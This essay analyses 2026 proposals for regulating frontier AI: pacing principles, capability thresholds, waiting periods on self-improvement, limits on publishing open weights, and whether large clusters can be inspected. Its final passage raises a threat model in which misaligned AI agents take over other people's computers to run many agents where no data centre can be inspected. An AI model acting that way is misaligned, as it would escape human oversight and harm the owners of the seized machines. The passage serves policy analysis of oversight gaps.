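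On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
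2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A government agency can extend the wait.
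5. **Pacing.** Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't say where to set the thresholds. Capability is closer to what people worry about, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ a lot in what they can do. But a regulator can calculate computing power before a training run begins, whereas it can measure capability only once there is a model to test. By then the weights exist, and someone could steal or publish them.

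OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

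Anyone with a model's weights can calculate its perplexity on a chosen text, which would make open-weight models the easiest to check. For closed models, outsiders have to trust the company or get access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman don't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

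Elon Musk suggested a limit that acts later, at public release. Outlook India reports that he endorsed pacing when Amodei published his September essay, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Each company can do this without a new institution, and outsiders can check it easily because they can see what is on sale.

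Companies already do some of this. OpenAI restricts the most powerful hacking features of its Astra model to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), it also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 earlier in 2026 and split the model into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve.

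| Proposal | Where it acts | Does it depend on nobody publishing comparable weights? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Not specified | Depends on which tools governments choose |
| Embedded evaluators | Inside each company | No, but they see only companies that admit them |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Internal use of new models | No, as long as open models trail the company's own |
| Amodei's and OpenAI's thresholds | Training and, in Amodei's plan, deployment | For training, no; for deployment, yes |
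| Mandatory testing | Mainly release, including publication | Yes, if a publisher can stay outside the scheme |
| Musk's suggestion | Public deployment | Yes |
| Restricted features of Astra and GPT-5.6 | Hosted deployment | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means that the limit lasts only until open models catch up, unless the open-weight developers cooperate.

### How much a waiting period would slow research

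Amodei's waiting period is unusual because it limits what a company does with its own unreleased model. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the company's existing models do. During a wait of *W* days the company carries on at the old speed, and completes work that would have taken only *W*/*k* days with the new model. The wait therefore costs it

*W* − *W*/*k* = *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

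| Speed-up from the new model (*k*) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 10 times | 12.6 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

The rule delays development only slightly while each model helps modestly with the next, but by almost its full length once that help becomes very large. This suits a speed limit, because Amodei wants to prevent a runaway process. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If a model's help doubled the speed of work on the next, the company would lose a week per model.

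The calculation assumes that the company keeps the new model away from capability research. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Much research is hard to classify. For example, a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable.

Frontier companies can't easily use published weights to get around the wait, because their existing models are usually at least as good as the open ones. Published weights matter more for companies the law doesn't cover, which can use any open model for research on the day it appears. If those companies didn't slow down, a leader that lost 45 days with every model would lose a six-month lead in about four models. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Parekh. He also thinks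 the delay Anthropic has already imposed on its next model is a serious disadvantage, writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Publication as the last point of control

After training a model, a developer can choose almost any form of release until it publishes the weights. For example, it can use staged access, starting with a few testers and admitting more people as evidence accumulates. It can also offer the model only as a hosted service, which researchers call structured access.

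Toh and Jain want regulators rather than developers to decide who gets what. Their plan has three tiers:

| Tier | Who it is for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the general public | Open weights, anonymous use acceptable |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Open weights at the lower end; registration and monitoring as capability rises |
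| Frontier AI | Vetted organisations | Hosted or structured access only, with identity checks and logs |

An independent body would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer couldn't get a powerful agent into the first tier by calling it an educational tool. If fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the body could give the model the narrowest access within its tier or provisionally move it up a tier. Current safeguards are so easy to remove that this rule would affect most capable open-weight models.

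The middle tier's weakness is that it allows gated downloads, in which only approved people may have the weights. Meta's LLaMA leaked under this arrangement. A single careless recipient can leak the weights, so for a dangerous model a gated download is closer to publication than to hosting.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers be allowed to publish a model only after showing credible evidence that people can effectively reduce its risks. They complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that Meta released an advanced open-weight model without a public assessment against the company's own safety framework.

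This is a problem even if every developer is honest. Suppose five companies each have a similar, dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

With a single shared test that has the same error rate, the chance is 10%. Without one, the most optimistic developer effectively decides for everyone. The true figure in that case would probably lie between 10% and the figure for fully independent tests, because companies use similar tests and learn from each other.

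The US government took a more permissive position in 2024. A report from its National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which Toh and Jain cite, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor risks and act later. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Monitoring can show when later releases need a rule, but the release that provided the evidence can't be undone.

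Mandatory testing is a compromise, because it restricts only models that prove dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research in a June 2026 essay. He wrote there that earlier policies such as transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough". By July he wanted the tests to cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, from any country, and Anthropic welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

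Even if open and closed models are treated alike, they should be tested differently. A hosted model with good filters may be safe enough to sell even if malicious users could do serious harm with its weights. Testers need to fine-tune an open-weight model for harm and evaluate the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer could then be justified in hosting a model but not in publishing one with the same capability.

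A testing law limited to the United States would cover Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but it couldn't stop Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing weights in China. If the US companies withheld a dangerous capability and a Chinese company then released the weights of a model that had it, Americans could still download that model, and the US companies would have less reason to keep supporting the law.

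Anthropic accepts that testing would need to be global, so China's government would have to agree. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. A pandemic would harm China wherever it started. Cooperation on hacking is probably harder, since governments hack each other and may not want to give that up. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the incident hotline that the White House had agreed with China, but a hotline only helps after something has gone wrong.

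There are some reasons for optimism. Only a few companies publish open-weight models near the frontier, and China's government has considerable power over those based there. British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so early testing of a Chinese model is possible, though the testers had no power to stop the release. They could use the hosted version, but a test that involves fine-tuning would normally need Moonshot's help.

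### The case against restricting publication

Technology companies defended open weights on 24 July in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison, 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed it by early August. The companies accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

One of their arguments is that letting a few companies control all the advanced models concentrates power, so a failure or bad decision at one company affects everyone who depends on it. Open weights would have protected customers from the Fable 5 shutdown, for example. But they would do less to spread power over the most demanding uses of AI, because anyone who wants to run thousands of agents still needs a large cluster. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an obvious interest in more people running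 their own models.

The companies also argue that openness makes AI safer by letting many people look for flaws. A closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and a few evaluators working under a company's conditions are a limited substitute for a research community. This is a good argument for publishing some capable models, but a weaker one for publishing every model, because researchers can learn a lot from one that is a year old. Some flaws may appear only in the most capable systems, though, and if those stayed closed, outside researchers would have to rely on whatever access the companies gave them.

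The companies also argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. This fits Hugging Face's experience in July, when it had to use open-weight models to investigate the attack on its servers. A provider could approve security teams in advance and give them a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. But an approval scheme can easily miss a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important free software, and applying during an emergency is difficult.

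In its reply, Anthropic agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. Amodei doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

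The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A security team can use a model to find a flaw in its software and fix it the same day, so equal access may well favour defenders who act quickly. Manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than a day, even with a model's help. It would be reasonable to accept the companies' argument for many hacking tools and Amodei's for advanced virology.

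Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question. Tests can show whether a model gives useful help with a virus, but not how many defenders would use the model, how fast they would act or how many attackers would try to use it. Someone would still have to judge those things.

The industry letter and the pacing letter appeared four days apart, and some companies were involved in both. The two are compatible if governments slow the most capable models and leave weaker ones open. Neither group of signatories proposed a capability threshold for separating them.

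### Making publication compulsory

The software engineer Gold published *An open letter to Dario* (2026) on the same day as Amodei's September essay. The letter proposes that any model a company offers to the public must be open-weight from the day of release, which is the opposite of a limit on publication. Models used only internally would be exempt, and governments could still have access to unreleased models.

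Gold thinks this would slow frontier development, whereas the rules Amodei wants would protect the companies that help write them. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams, so each new rule makes it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. His suspicion has some support, as Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws, while Amodei asks in his November essay that states remain free to go further.

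Gold doesn't explain in detail why compulsory publication would slow AI development, but it would probably do so by reducing profits. As an invented example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month above its running costs until an open model matches it four months later. The developer earns $1.2 billion and can pay for the next model. If it has to publish the weights on the first day, other companies can sell the same model at close to cost. Its earnings might then fall to $50 million a month, or $200 million in total, and investors would hesitate to finance another model.

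The exemption for internal models weakens this considerably. A company could keep its best model in-house and use it to trade shares, or to write software and design drugs to sell. It could also use the model to build the next one. Profits from selling access would fall, but the self-improvement that worries Amodei could continue out of public view. Gold says there is nothing in his law to "game or dodge", but companies would argue about whether a model offered to 500 selected customers was available to the public.

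The law would also rule out hosting a model first and publishing it later. Followers would get the leaders' weights for free, so they would not need distillation. The best public models might improve more slowly, and the gap between leaders and followers might almost disappear. That might suit someone who worries most about a few companies holding too much power, but the law would make dangerous capabilities available to everyone as soon as a company started selling access to them.

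### Whether large-scale AI research needs visible clusters

Even if open weights defeat limits on misuse, they might not defeat limits meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Research on that scale would need a great many agents, and computing power for their experiments. The danger no longer seems remote to the companies involved. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra at a high level for self-improvement.

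The table shows what different amounts of hardware could do, assuming $3 an hour for each processor and 20 agents on each eight-processor machine. The last column is the time needed for one training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the processors did nothing else.

| Processors | Agents at once | Rent per hour | One large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
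| 8 | 20 | $24 | 99 years |
| 400 | 1,000 | $1,200 | 2 years |
| 40,000 | 100,000 | $120,000 | 1 week |

Someone with eight processors can commit fraud or attack a company, but they can't do much to speed up frontier research. With 40,000, they could run an enormous research effort, but the electricity company, the chip supplier and probably the neighbours would know about it. At 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, the cluster would draw 60 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes.

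On this argument, a government doesn't have to find every copy of Kimi, because most people who hold one lack the hardware to start an intelligence explosion. It has to control perhaps a few hundred large clusters. The argument supports limits on what cluster owners do with AI, including with their own unreleased models. A ban on selling the newest model to the public wouldn't be enough, because the leading companies could still use it for research.

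The argument holds only if research requires large experiments. Four hundred processors could repeat one of the 6.9-billion-weight training runs in *Deep Ignorance* in under two days. If agents can discover better methods on models of that size, a modest cluster could contribute a good deal to research, though applying those methods to a frontier model would still require a large cluster.

A more serious reply is that states and large companies already have large clusters and can run open models on them. A cloud company that uses 40,000 processors to answer customers' questions by day could switch them to AI research overnight, and its electricity use would look much the same. Published weights matter most to owners who have the hardware but no strong model of their own. Such owners avoid the cost and delay of training one, and no developer can cut off their access. Alibaba and the leading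 American companies gain less because they already have good models.

An inspector would need to know what each cluster is running. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't see what runs on a cluster owned by a bank or a foreign ministry. Cloud companies could report customers who rent thousands of processors, but a state that owns its machines can refuse to let inspectors in. The remaining options are chip controls and agreements between governments. The United States has already tightened its rules on remote access to chips, which led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI.

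Most of these owners would start with a model some months behind the frontier. If an intelligence explosion requires a certain level of capability, open models will presumably reach it later than the leading closed ones, which would give the countries involved a little time to agree on rules. But the hardware requirement will shrink. If the computing needed to run an agent halved every year, 5,000 processors could run 100,000 agents in three years, and there would be many more clusters to inspect.

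The processors might also be spread across many places. Amodei feared in September that misaligned agents could take over large numbers of other people's computers. Slow connections would make such a network poor at training large models, but it could run many small agents, and there would be no data centre to inspect.
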